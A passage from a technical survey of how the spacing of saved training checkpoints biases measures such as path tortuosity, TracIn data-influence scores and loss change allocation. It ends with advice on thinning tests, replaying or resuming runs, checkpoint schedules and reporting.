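Tortuosity falls in every column as the checkpoints get further apart, as the triangle inequality requires. The four tasks keep the same order within each row, but the order can reverse when values come from different rows. The order-four task measured at every 20th checkpoint has a tortuosity of 1.713, lower than the order-three task's 1.838 measured at every checkpoint. Someone who took these two figures from studies with different schedules would wrongly conclude that the harder task followed the more direct route.

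The table also shows that the order-four path is nearly smooth from one step to the next but bends over tens of steps. Using every second checkpoint instead of every one shortens the path by only 0.3%, whereas it would shorten a random walk by 29%. Going from every 10th checkpoint to every 20th shortens the order-four path by 10%. These networks trained on all their data at once, without the randomness of small batches, so a language model's activity may well follow a rougher path.

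Thinning the checkpoints removes a larger share of the detour on easy tasks than on hard ones. The excess over a straight path falls by 64% for order one (from 0.261 to 0.094) but by 32% for order four (from 1.049 to 0.713).

#### Runs of different lengths

The number of output classes rises with the interaction order in this experiment, which could make the path less direct. Krishnagopal therefore repeated it with only two classes, an odd or even number of positive signs, and stopped each run at 75% validation accuracy. Tortuosity still rose, from 1.014 at order one to 1.723, 1.872 and 4.177 at successively higher orders.

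But the order-one runs stopped after an average of 1.9 epochs and the order-four runs after 175.3. A path with a single gap always has a tortuosity of exactly 1, so the easiest task could hardly have scored much above 1. Another control gave every run the same number of updates, which avoids this problem. After 300 updates, tortuosity was 1.270, 2.878, 3.152 and 5.142 for orders one to four. Orders two and three were nearly tied at some shorter durations and swapped places at 60 updates, but the overall trend was already present after 20. Accuracy differed between the tasks in this comparison, so the two controls complement each other.

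Tortuosity also rises if the straight-line distance between a path's endpoints gets shorter. At 300 updates, the order-four path was 2.9 times as long as the order-one path, while its endpoints were 29% closer together. Reporting both numbers shows how much of the difference in tortuosity comes from extra movement.

The trend also appeared in networks that classified images. On drawings of simple shapes, mean tortuosity rose from 3.01 to 4.93 and 7.13 as the task combined one, two and three features such as position and size. On strips of three photographs, it rose from 1.54 to 4.41 and 8.13. These experiments recorded one checkpoint per epoch. In one of the order-one runs on photographs, the path length and the straight distance were both 1.277, as they would be if the path had only one gap between checkpoints.

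#### The path and later stability

The route may also help predict what happens next. In 120 new runs, Krishnagopal trained each network for another 30 epochs and measured how far its activity drifted. A separate test measured how sensitive the activity was to random changes to the weights, each 2% of their overall size. Among runs on the same task, those with more tortuous paths drifted more and were more sensitive (standardised coefficients of 0.87 and 0.51). The straight-line distance from start to end predicted neither drift nor sensitivity.

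Checkpoint spacing can't explain this result, because all the runs had 180 recorded epochs. But a network that was still fluctuating at epoch 180 would have both a longer path and more drift afterwards. The link may therefore reflect continued fluctuation at the end of training rather than how the representation formed. Calculating tortuosity from only the first half of each run would help to separate these explanations.

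Krishnagopal also tested an optimiser that penalises updates that cause large changes in internal activity. At similar accuracy, its paths had a tortuosity of 1.895, compared with 2.663 for Adam. It needed more steps than Adam (66 against 47), and extra checkpoints tend to raise tortuosity, so the number of checkpoints does not explain its lower tortuosity.

### Directness from eight checkpoints

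Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, used a similar score on far fewer checkpoints. They broke down the activity of a layer into components, kept only some of them and ran the rest of the model on this simplified activity. For a series of eight measurements x₁ to x₈, their directness score is

|x₈ − x₁| / Σ |xⱼ₊₁ − xⱼ|.

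This is the reciprocal of tortuosity, so 1 means steady movement in one direction. Across seven models, the median was 0.72 for the effect on the model's predictions, 0.56 for the share of components kept and 0.46 for the error in reconstructing the original activity. The last two measures therefore reversed direction more often or more strongly during training than the first.

Bernas and colleagues call the score a diagnostic over eight checkpoint ranks, "not a claim about smoothness between checkpoints". Adding checkpoints could only lower the score. The gaps between checkpoints also differ greatly by model, ranging from 19,000 to 28,000 steps for Pythia-160M and from 193,000 to 291,000 for OLMo-1B.

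The score's baselines also depend on the number of gaps. Over seven gaps, pure noise around a constant value would give a directness of about 1/7, or 0.14, and a random walk would give about 1/√7, or 0.38. The median of 0.46 for reconstruction error is not far above the random-walk value. With 143 gaps, the two baselines would be about 0.007 and 0.08, so scores from different numbers of checkpoints are not comparable. Bernas and colleagues ran Pythia-70M at 16 checkpoints and used eight of them to match the other models. Calculating the model's score with all 16 checkpoints and with those eight would be an easy test of how much the schedule matters.

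Drawing a curve between checkpoints does not recover the length missed between them. In *A Picture of the Space of Typical Learnable Tasks*, Ramesh, Mao and colleagues (2022) measured how far the predictions of image classifiers travelled during training, and joined neighbouring checkpoints with the shortest possible curve. Such a curve is as long as the distance between its ends, so the total is still a lower bound on the length of the training path.

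The measured path was about 40 times longer in a form of meta-learning, where the network trains on a stream of small tasks with few classes each, than in ordinary supervised training. Sparse checkpoints probably miss more of the length of a path that jumps between tasks than of a smoother one, so the true ratio may be even higher if both kinds of run had equally spaced checkpoints.

### TracIn: adding up the influence of a training example

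Totals that estimate an integral approach a fixed value as checkpoints get closer together, but they can be far from it when checkpoints are sparse. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such total, TracIn, which estimates how much a training example z helped a model with a test example z′.

If each step uses one training example, the ideal influence of z is the total fall in the loss on z′ over the steps that trained on z. Adding the influences of all training examples gives exactly the loss on z′ at the start minus the loss at the end. For a small step with learning rate η, the fall in loss is approximately

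η ∇ℓ(w, z) · ∇ℓ(w, z′).

The gradient ∇ℓ lists how the loss on an example would change with each weight. The dot product is positive if a step that lowers the loss on z also lowers it on z′. Calculating it at every step would mean replaying the whole run, so the practical version, TracInCP, adds it up over k saved checkpoints:

TracInCP(z, z′) = Σ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z′).

The formula assumes that between one checkpoint and the next, the model trains on each example exactly once and the learning rate stays constant. The weights when the model trains on a given example are unknown, so the formula uses the weights at the next checkpoint.

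If checkpoints are several passes through the data apart, each product has to be counted several times. Otherwise, removing checkpoints shrinks the total, and an uneven schedule gives too much weight to the parts of training where checkpoints are close together. With equal weights, Pythia's checkpoints from step 1 to step 512 would supply about 7% of the terms in the sum, although they cover less than 0.4% of the run.

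Language models often train on a document only once during pretraining, so its actual effect falls within a single gap between checkpoints. For such cases, Pruthi and colleagues instead interpret the total as an estimate of the influence an example would have had if the model had trained on it at every checkpoint.

#### A model with one weight

A small example shows how large the error can be. Take a model with a single weight w that starts at 0, and suppose that the training example and the test example both have the loss ½(w − 1)². With a learning rate of 0.1, each step brings w 10% closer to 1. Over 20 steps, the loss falls by 0.493. The estimates below count each checkpoint once for every step in its gap:

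| Spacing | Using the checkpoint at the end of each gap | Using the checkpoint at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.420 | 0.519 |
| 5 steps | 0.264 | 0.756 |
| 10 steps | 0.136 | 1.122 |

At a spacing of ten steps, the rule used by TracInCP gives little more than a quarter of the true influence, because most of the learning happens before the first checkpoint it includes. Using the checkpoint at the start of each gap instead gives more than twice the true influence. Averaging the two estimates is more accurate, giving 0.510 at five-step spacing, which is within 4% of the true value. At fine spacing, halving the gaps roughly halves the error of either rule on its own.

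Sparse checkpoints can change the ranking of training examples because they affect some examples' totals more than others. Suppose one example has gradient products of 8, 1, 0 and 0 at four checkpoints, and another has 2 at each. The totals are 9 and 8. Without the first checkpoint they are 1 and 6, so the ranking reverses.

#### How the choice of checkpoints changes the scores

Pruthi and colleagues found differences of this kind between checkpoints of a network trained on CIFAR-10. They gave 10% of the images wrong labels and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. This influence tends to be high for mislabelled images. The top 10% of the ranking contained more mislabelled deer and frogs when they used the checkpoint from epoch 30, and more mislabelled trucks when they used the one from epoch 150. They suggest that the network learned different classes at different times.

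On a smaller network that classified handwritten digits, influence could be calculated at every step and compared with TracInCP. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full calculation better than the final checkpoint did. Adding checkpoints improved the match, and checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly were more useful than evenly spaced ones. For finding mislabelled digits, the full calculation was only slightly better than TracInCP.

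Recent work often uses very few checkpoints. To save computation, *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) applies TracIn to the final checkpoint alone, where the gradients of well-learned examples are small. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) uses three checkpoints, chosen after large drops in the validation loss. That choice follows the advice of Pruthi and colleagues, but it favours examples that mattered during those drops.

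*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses five or six evenly spaced checkpoints and averages the scores over 10 or 20 training runs. Averaging reduces the effect of differences between runs, but it doesn't remove any error caused by the checkpoint schedule, which all the runs share.

A few checkpoints may be enough for some purposes. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) proposes a related method and reports strong performance with relatively few evenly sampled steps. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that using only selected checkpoints may make TracInCP less accurate.

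The most direct test of Pythia's own spacing comes from Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*. They define the influence of a batch as the amount by which its update reduces the squared distance to the final weights. If the update at step t is Δ, this equals

2Δ · (w(T) − w(t)) − |Δ|².

The total over all batches is the squared distance from the initial to the final weights, whatever happens in between. Dividing it among individual examples requires gradients at each step, so the group estimated them from the checkpoint at the start of each gap. For Pythia-70M, they compared these estimates with exact values in three gaps, each 1,000 steps wide:

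| Gap | Growth in step count | Rank correlation with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1,000 to 2,000 | 2.00 times | 0.592 |
| Steps 10,000 to 11,000 | 1.10 times | 0.811 |
| Steps 100,000 to 101,000 | 1.01 times | 0.947 |

The same checkpoint spacing gives a reliable ranking late in the run but a poor one early on. This would be expected if the model changes less over 1,000 steps after 100,000 steps of training than near the start.

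Nishida and colleagues report that literary texts contribute more to the path towards the final weights early in training, and that scientific and technical texts contribute more later. The pattern was broadly the same across 18 model configurations, and averages over many examples vary less than individual scores. But the early estimates are the least accurate, and averaging would not remove an error that affected one kind of text more than another.

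Replaying training between checkpoints can remove the spacing error. *Dynamic Influence Tracker* (2025) saves the learning rates and the contents of each batch along with the checkpoints, then reruns training from the nearest checkpoint to recover the weights in between. Fewer checkpoints use less storage but require more recomputation. With Adam, the replay would also need the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, which are not part of the weights.

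Even a complete record of the training path would leave other errors. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. TracIn found at most about a third of the right documents. They also tested a simpler method that compares gradients. In one setting, two changes unrelated to checkpoint spacing raised the share it found from 1% to 100%. They changed the loss function and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens.

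### Dividing the fall in loss among the weights

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, divide the change in loss among a network's weights instead of its training examples. Their method, loss change allocation, starts from the integral

L(w(T)) − L(w(0)) = ∫ ∇L(w) · dw,

where L is the loss on the whole training set. For a small step, the share of weight i is the slope of the loss in its direction multiplied by the distance it moves:

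A(t, i) = ∇L(w(t))ᵢ · (wᵢ(t+1) − wᵢ(t)).

A negative share means the weight helped reduce the loss. If the slope hardly changes within a step, the shares add up to the actual change in loss.

In practice, the slope changed a lot within a single step. Lan and colleagues calculated the shares at every step for nine combinations of small image classifier and optimiser. The simple formula overestimated the total fall in loss by 75% to 4,250%.

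The valley model of the loss, with learning rate η and curvature S, explains why. In that model, the ratio of the estimated fall to the true fall is

1 / (1 − ηS/2).

If ηS is 0.1, the estimate is 5% too high, as in the one-weight example with a checkpoint at every step (0.519 instead of 0.493). If ηS is 1.9, the estimate is 20 times the true value. If ηS is 2, the edge of stability, the loss does not change, but the estimate from the slope at the starting point is still a decrease.

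Lan and colleagues corrected this by measuring the slope within each step as well. They replaced the starting slope with

(slope at the start + 4 × slope at the midpoint + slope at the end) / 6,

and divided the step further if the error was still too large. This brought the total error below 0.3% in all nine cases. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) applies the same kind of integral to single updates and likewise finds that the simple estimate leaves a remainder that depends on the curvature.

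These errors are compatible with the correlation of 0.978 that Pruthi and colleagues found between their single-step estimates and the actual changes in loss. Estimates that are all too large by the same factor can still correlate strongly with the actual values.

#### What a straight line between checkpoints gets wrong

Researchers could apply the corrected formula along a straight line between two distant checkpoints. This would give the correct total change in loss, because the loss depends only on the weights and the integral is therefore the same along every path between the two checkpoints. But it might not divide that total correctly among the weights.

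Suppose a network has two weights, x and y, and a loss of 1 − xy. Both weights start at 0 and end at 1, so the loss falls from 1 to 0. If x moves first, it gets no credit, because changing x has no effect on the loss while y is 0. When y then moves, it gets credit for the whole fall. A straight line between the first and last checkpoints would give each weight half the credit. An extra checkpoint between the two moves would correct this error.

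Weights in real networks change direction far more often. In a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, Lan and colleagues found that a weight reversed direction once every 6.7 steps on average. In a typical step, only 50 to 58% of the weights in their networks helped reduce the loss, and individual weights alternated between helping and hurting. Over a long gap between checkpoints, these contributions largely cancel. A weight's net contribution therefore settles as checkpoints get denser, but separate totals for its helpful and harmful movements keep growing.

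Some of their findings depend on this fine detail. In the residual network, the movements of the first and last layers raised the loss overall, even though training as a whole lowered it. Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer was reacting too late to changes in the others. The optimiser used momentum, which blends each new gradient with earlier ones, so its updates used information that was on average nine steps old. Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart could not have shown such a short lag. As they shortened the lag for the last layer alone, that layer's contribution changed almost linearly from raising the loss to lowering it.

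## Testing a conclusion against spacing and choosing a schedule

Researchers rarely have a checkpoint from every step, so they can't compare a result from sparse checkpoints with the complete training path. But they can drop some of the checkpoints they have and see whether the result changes. If it does, they may need denser data, which they can sometimes get without saving every step.

### The thinning test

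The thinning test repeats an analysis on smaller and smaller subsets of the checkpoints:

1. State the conclusion as a number or a ranking and compute it from all the checkpoints.
2. Keep every second checkpoint and redo the whole analysis, including any thresholds, rankings or fitted curves that depend on the data. Then do the same with every fifth and every tenth.
3. At each level of thinning, vary which checkpoint comes first. Keeping every fifth checkpoint can produce five different subsets.
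4. Compare the change from one level to the next with the spread among subsets at the same level.

The third step matters because the result can depend on which checkpoints a subset happens to include. Pythia-160M's accuracy on the naming task is lowest at step 2,000. If a researcher keeps every fifth checkpoint from step 1,000 onwards, only one of the five possible subsets includes that step. Yamaguchi and colleagues varied the first checkpoint for a similar reason when they averaged scores over the second half of training. The downstream score improved in 11 of their 12 comparisons wherever they started the average, and the mean gain changed by at most 0.3 points.

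When the measure is a path length, every subset of checkpoints should include the first and last, so that only the ones in between vary. On a schedule like Pythia's, moving forward five checkpoints multiplies the step count by 32 early in training but adds 5,000 steps later, so it is clearer to state the gaps themselves than to write "every fifth checkpoint".

If a result drifts steadily in one direction as the gaps widen, the full schedule is probably too coarse as well, because there is no reason for the drift to stop at the finest spacing available. If the result stays the same, it is insensitive to spacing over the range tested. Qiao and colleagues made the gaps between the four checkpoints they averaged five times as wide, and this barely changed how well the averaged model predicted text. They call this a robustness check on one run, not a guarantee for other spacings or tasks.

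Thinning cannot show what happened between checkpoints at the finest spacing. If the full schedule misses a short dip, so does every subset of it, and the conclusion that there was no dip passes the test. A false slow wave in the full schedule can also remain after thinning.

### Which conclusions survive thinning

How much thinning matters depends on the kind of conclusion. *Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) tested two kinds on the same runs. Its method breaks down the changes in a model's weights between successive checkpoints into modes, which are directions along which many weights move together in fixed proportion. It then ranks the modes by how much they change the model's output.

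Honarvar trained five small transformers on an induction task for 100,000 steps and saved the weights every 100 steps. The analysis was then repeated on every second, fifth and tenth checkpoint, with new modes each time:

| Spacing | Modes that carry 90% of the effect on the output | Overlap of the five leading modes with those at 100-step spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 3.0 | 1 |
| 200 steps | 2.2 | 0.850 |
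| 500 steps | 2.0 | 0.743 |
| 1,000 steps | 2.0 | 0.527 |

The overlap is the average squared cosine of the angles between the two five-dimensional spaces that the modes span. It is 1 if the spaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In similar runs, the recorded changes together spanned only about 50 dimensions, so two random sets of five directions within that space would overlap by about 0.1.

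The conclusion that a few directions account for most of the change held at every spacing. In every run, the five leading modes reproduced the combined effect of all the modes with an R² of at least 0.968. But a study using 1,000-step spacing would have identified a substantially different set of directions from one using 100-step spacing.

Honarvar describes the number of modes as nearly stable, but its largest rise, from 2.2 to 3.0, came between the two finest spacings. The number could keep rising at finer spacings. Honarvar did not analyze every step, which would have required 100,000 changes per run.

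The count also depended on the schedule in Pythia-70M. With 51 released checkpoints, 13 modes carried 90% of the effect. With 101 checkpoints, it took 21 modes. The number of modes can't exceed the number of gaps between checkpoints, so adding checkpoints raises the maximum. As a share of that maximum, the count fell from 26% to 21%. Honarvar therefore claims only that the change was concentrated under the schedules tested, not that the counts had reached their final values.

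Comparisons between runs can be more reliable than the values themselves if the runs have the same spacing. For instance, Krishnagopal's tortuosity scores fell with every round of thinning, but the ranking of the four tasks stayed the same.

#### Wrong labels and wrong order

Even two uses of the same measure can respond differently to thinning. In *Loss Knows Best*, Alwis, Chandra and colleagues (2026) used checkpoints to find labelling mistakes in videos. They trained a model on one set of videos and saved it after each of 200 epochs. They then ran every checkpoint on other videos and averaged each frame's loss across the checkpoints. A frame with a high average is more likely to have a wrong label.

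They tested the method on recordings of gallbladder operations, in which each frame's label gives the phase of the operation. In ten videos they gave some segments the wrong phase, and in ten others they swapped two neighbouring phases. The scores below are the chance, in per cent, that a frame with an error has a higher average loss than a frame without one, so guessing gives 50:

| Checkpoints used | Number | Wrong labels | Wrong order |
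|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 92.0 | 78.5 |
| Every 2nd | 100 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| Every 5th | 40 | 87.0 | 62.4 |
| Every 10th | 20 | 85.7 | 52.3 |
| Every 2nd in the first quarter, then every 5th | 55 | 88.5 | 69.7 |
| Last only | 1 | 81.8 | 44.6 |

With a tenth of the checkpoints, the method still found most wrong labels but was close to chance at detecting wrong order. Alwis and colleagues suggest that a wrong label keeps the loss high through much of training, so a few checkpoints are enough to reveal it. The signs of wrong order may appear only at particular checkpoints.

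Wider gaps may not fully explain the drop from 78.5 to 70.8. If each frame's loss changed smoothly, averaging every second checkpoint would give almost the same result as averaging all of them. The drop therefore suggests that the loss fluctuated a lot from epoch to epoch, and an average of fewer noisy values is less reliable whatever their spacing. The study gives one score for each level of thinning. Results for all ten possible subsets of 20 checkpoints would show how much the score depends on which epochs are included.

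The uneven schedule in the table adds 15 early checkpoints to the 40 in the every-fifth schedule. This raises the score for wrong order from 62.4 to 69.7, nearly as high as with 100 evenly spaced checkpoints. On this task, extra checkpoints helped most in the first quarter of training.

### Logging every step and replaying the run

The way to get denser data with the least storage is to compute some measures during training and save only the results. A thousand numbers per step would take up about 0.6 GB over a 143,000-step run. The log could also include each measure's highest and lowest values since the last checkpoint, which would show a short dip even if nobody keeps the full record. Researchers can't use a log to answer questions they didn't think of before the run, as they can with saved weights.

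Computing time can also limit how often a measure is worth logging. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, used a test that took about one second on a 77-million-parameter model, 14 times as long as a training step. Running it every 500 steps added 2.8% to the training time, while running it at every step would have made training about 15 times as long.

Another option is to train twice and use the first run to decide which checkpoints to save in the second. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, did this with small transformers that learned to add numbers modulo 97. The first run saved no weights, but every 100 steps it recorded the training loss, the accuracy, the overall size of the weights and a hash (a short fingerprint of the model's exact state). A fixed rule then chose steps from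 this record. The second run repeated the training from the same seed and saved the weights only at those steps, after checking that the hash, loss and weight size matched the first run's, and it stopped if any of them didn't.

The first pass covered about 6,000 recorded points across 20 runs, and Truong saved 145 of these points. The 100-step record also affected which steps Truong chose, because some runs fell back below 95% test accuracy long after first reaching it. A rule based only on current accuracy would have treated those late points as if the model had not yet learned the task. Truong instead used the first time each run reached 95%, which changed the classification of 47 points.

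Two runs from the same seed can still differ, because a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors. Truong forced the software to use deterministic calculations, ran the same continuation twice from early, middle and late checkpoints, and required the weights, the optimiser's state and the raw outputs to match bit for bit. Comparing only accuracy would have been too weak a test, because two different models can have the same accuracy.

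*ZOCheck* (2026), which describes a system for recovering interrupted fine-tuning runs, notes that matching loss curves are also too weak to show that a resumed run reproduces the original. Its tests hashed all the weights after every step, and the hashes exactly matched those from uninterrupted training. Exact replay is harder for large models. *CRIUgpu* (2025), which describes a way to save and restore programs running on GPUs, warns that small discrepancies accumulate in long jobs spread over many GPUs. Even software designed for exact repetition guarantees it only on the same hardware and with the same software.

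A replay also takes as much computing time as the original run, unless it can start from a saved state near the steps of interest.

### Resuming from a released checkpoint

Researchers who did not train the original model can try to resume training from a public checkpoint and save more often, but they need much more than the weights. *CropCop* (2026), a plant-disease classifier trained in time-limited sessions, saved the states of the optimiser and random-number generators and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data, among other things. This was meant to prevent an interrupted run from "silently becoming a different experiment".

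Liu and colleagues measured how much a tiny error at the restart can matter. They trained the 77-million-parameter model for 5,000 steps, then continued it twice from each of ten checkpoints, using the same batches both times. One continuation started from the exact checkpoint, and the other started after they had shifted the weights in a random direction by a hundred-thousandth of their overall size.

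After 200 steps, they compared the two models' updates, dividing the size of the difference by the size of the original update. The updates differed by 0.039, or about 4%, from step 4,000 and by 0.960 from step 2,000. The paper calls the steps taken from step 2,000 nearly independent. This slightly overstates it, because two unrelated updates of equal size would differ by √2, or about 1.41, and a difference of 0.960 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.54. Changing the order of the batches gave an average difference of about 1.43.

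In the continuations from step 2,000, the two models had almost the same loss but disagreed on the most likely next token 35.7% of the time and gave different answers to 16.2% of benchmark questions. A resumed run can therefore match the original run's loss and still be a different model, which could matter for a study of individual heads, neurons or facts.

The optimiser's state matters as much as the weights. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. Liu and colleagues shifted the weights and each of these averages by the same relative amount, and found average update differences of 0.505 for the weights, 0.507 for the gradient average and 0.529 for the squared-gradient average. Resuming from the weights alone means rebuilding both averages from scratch, a far larger change than the ones they tested.

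No fixed list of steps is safe to resume from. In three runs with different seeds, the diagnostic marked the checkpoints at steps 2,000, 1,500 and 3,500, respectively, as most sensitive, and in the third run the updates differed by only 0.236. Across the ten checkpoints of the first run, the difference between updates rose almost in proportion to the learning rate (correlation 0.984). Resuming is therefore likely to be riskiest when the learning rate is high, which in many runs is soon after warmup. Pythia's released checkpoints are also too far apart in that period for many questions. The effect may be weaker in larger models. In continuations of OLMo 2 1B, similar shifts changed only 2.3% of the most likely tokens after 200 steps.

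Researchers can check a resumed run by continuing it to the next released checkpoint. If they resume Pythia at step 1,000 and the weights match the official ones exactly at step 2,000, the new checkpoints almost certainly show what happened in the original run. If the weights don't match, the new checkpoints show one way training could have gone from step 1,000. Several continuations with slightly different starting points would show whether the event of interest occurs each time and how much its timing varies.

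Comparisons between checkpoints are more reliable when the continuations are shorter. Truong continued training from each checkpoint several times with different batches and measured how the test loss responded to a brief increase in weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the relevant variation after 500 steps but 53% after 2,000 steps, and the rest came from differences between continuations.

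### Training a new run

If exact replay is impossible, researchers can train a new model with the same settings and save checkpoints more often, as Dahiya and Blondin did for Pythia-160M. The new run can show how an event unfolds, but not exactly when it happened in the original run.

To save money, a new run may cover only the early part of training. It should then follow the original long run's learning rate schedule and stop early, instead of compressing the whole schedule into fewer steps. *EvoLM* (2025) found that a checkpoint taken at 40 billion tokens from a longer run did not match a model trained for exactly 40 billion tokens with its own complete schedule, and it warns against substituting the first for the second. For the same reason, a short run with its own complete schedule should not be used to reproduce the start of a long one.

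The size of the mismatch depends on the stage of training. Dahiya and Blondin's model card lists 10,000 steps and a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along half a cosine wave, but it does not state how many steps the decay was set to take. If the rate was set to reach zero at step 10,000, then by step 2,850, where accuracy was lowest, it would have fallen nearly a fifth below its peak. If it was set to reach zero at step 143,000, it would have fallen only about 0.1% by step 2,850.

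Sometimes another public suite already has the necessary checkpoints. He et al. wanted to study changes near step 1,000, so they chose Pythia and checked the results on OLMo 2. They rejected TinyLlama, whose first intermediate checkpoint is at step 5,000, and SmolLM3, whose checkpoints are 40,000 steps apart.

### Choosing the gap

The right spacing depends on what the study has to measure. An onset dated to the midpoint of a gap has a standard error of d/√12, so to keep that error within s steps, the gap can be at most

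d = √12 · s ≈ 3.5s.

Checkpoints can be at most L/k steps apart to guarantee k readings of a state that lasts L steps. Three readings of a 150-step dip therefore allow a gap of at most 50 steps. A standard error of 15 steps allows a gap of 52 steps.

Closer checkpoints help only if the measurements are precise enough. Wilam compared the change between neighbouring checkpoints of OpenCoder with the difference between two measurements of the same checkpoint. At 1,000-step spacing, the change was typically 8.6 times as large as that difference at the start of the record and 3.6 times as large at 84 billion tokens. The spacing therefore limited how precisely changes could be dated. If the ratio had been below 1, better measurements would have helped more than denser checkpoints.

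### A schedule for a 160-million-parameter model

A checkpoint of a model with 160 million parameters takes up 0.32 GB at two bytes per weight. Resuming training also requires Adam's two running averages. Storing the weights and both averages at four bytes per number takes 1.92 GB. Honarvar's 101 checkpoints of Pythia-70M fit this kind of estimate. At four bytes per weight, they took up about 28.5 GB, or 0.28 GB each.

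| Schedule | Checkpoints | Weights only | With optimiser state | Widest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 143,000 | 46 TB | 275 TB | 1 step |
| Every 50 steps | 2,860 | 0.9 TB | 5.5 TB | 50 steps |
| Every 1,000 steps | 143 | 46 GB | 275 GB | 1,000 steps |
| Mixed schedule | 132 | 42 GB | 253 GB | 50 steps in the dense window, about 21,000 late in training |

Most groups cannot save every step, but they can save every 50 steps if they need only the weights. The mixed schedule uses slightly less storage than saving every 1,000 steps and has three parts.

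The first part is a logarithmic series with checkpoints at steps 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, then four per doubling up to step 131,072, and a final one at step 143,000. After step 16, each checkpoint comes about 19% later than the one before, except the last, which comes about 9% later.

The second part is a dense window from step 500 to step 3,000, with a checkpoint every 50 steps. It replaces the logarithmic checkpoints in that range, where many abilities develop in Pythia and the released schedule has few checkpoints. Researchers interested in a later event would move the window. If they don't know when the event happens, recording measures that take little compute during a trial run can help them decide where to place the window.

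The third part lets us compare rates of change over equal gaps, which a logarithmic series alone does not. The mixed schedule picks 11 steps from 4,096 to 131,072, each about 1.4 times the one before. It saves three more checkpoints 1, 50 and 1,000 steps after each. Together with the dense window, these checkpoints let us compare changes over 50 and 1,000 steps from early in training until near the end.

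Comparing several gaps at the same point in training also shows what kind of movement is happening. The distance between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart is 20 times the distance between checkpoints 50 steps apart if the model moves in a straight line, about 4.5 times if it follows a random walk, and the same if the apparent movement is only noise. The one-step gaps can reveal weights that flip back and forth at every step.

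Checkpoints that are very close together need to be stored more precisely because, as Liu and colleagues point out, rounding can erase a small enough change in the weights. Storing four bytes per weight for the 11 chosen steps and their 33 companions would add about 14 GB.

The main weakness of the mixed schedule is its wide gaps late in training, where a state could last 20,000 steps without appearing in any checkpoint. Adding a checkpoint every 1,000 steps from step 4,000 onwards would reduce these gaps to at most 1,000 steps. It would bring total storage for the weights to about 87 GB, less than a tenth of the space needed to save them every 50 steps.

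Developers can also keep a temporary store of recent checkpoints. Saving every 50 steps and deleting all but the latest 20 would take 6.4 GB. If a logged measure suddenly jumps, they can keep those 20 permanently as a dense record of the 1,000 steps before the jump. Checkpoints kept this way overrepresent unusual moments, so they should not count towards average rates of change.

### What a study should report

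Readers can judge the effect of spacing only if they know exactly which checkpoints a study used. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues list every step for each model, which is more useful than a count or a range. In their GPT-2 list, however, steps 12,000, 15,000 and 20,000 each appear twice and out of order, so it is best to generate such lists directly from the analysis code. A study should also report missing or faulty files. Wang and colleagues name the defective Pythia-1B checkpoint and state which measurements they excluded because of it.

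The table rewrites some typical claims, using figures from Pythia, OpenCoder and Krishnagopal's networks:

| What to report | Incomplete | More complete |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Induction heads appeared at step 1,000. | Induction heads appeared after step 512 and by step 1,000. |
| Rate | Turnover fell from 54% to 19%. | Over 1,000-step gaps, turnover beyond the noise floor fell from 54% to 19%. |
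| Noise floor | The method is reliable. | Two measurements of the same checkpoint differed by 16%. |
| Path measure | Tortuosity was 2.05. | Tortuosity was 2.05 with every step and 1.90 with every tenth. |
| Transients | There were no temporary dips. | No dip lasted 1,000 steps or more after step 1,000. Shorter ones could have gone unseen. |

A reported onset also needs its criterion, including any threshold or persistence rule. If a statistical method produced the date, testing the method on artificial changes at known steps will show whether it is biased. In Wilam's test, the rule's typical date was never earlier than the true one, so Wilam treats any date from the rule as an upper bound.

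The shortest transient detectable in a study depends on the stage of training, so a single figure for the whole run can mislead. On the mixed schedule, any state that lasts at least 50 steps between steps 500 and 3,000 will be present at one or more checkpoints, but after step 110,000 a state might have to last about 21,000 steps to guarantee this. Only one reading is guaranteed in either case, and the effect must also be large enough to distinguish from noise.
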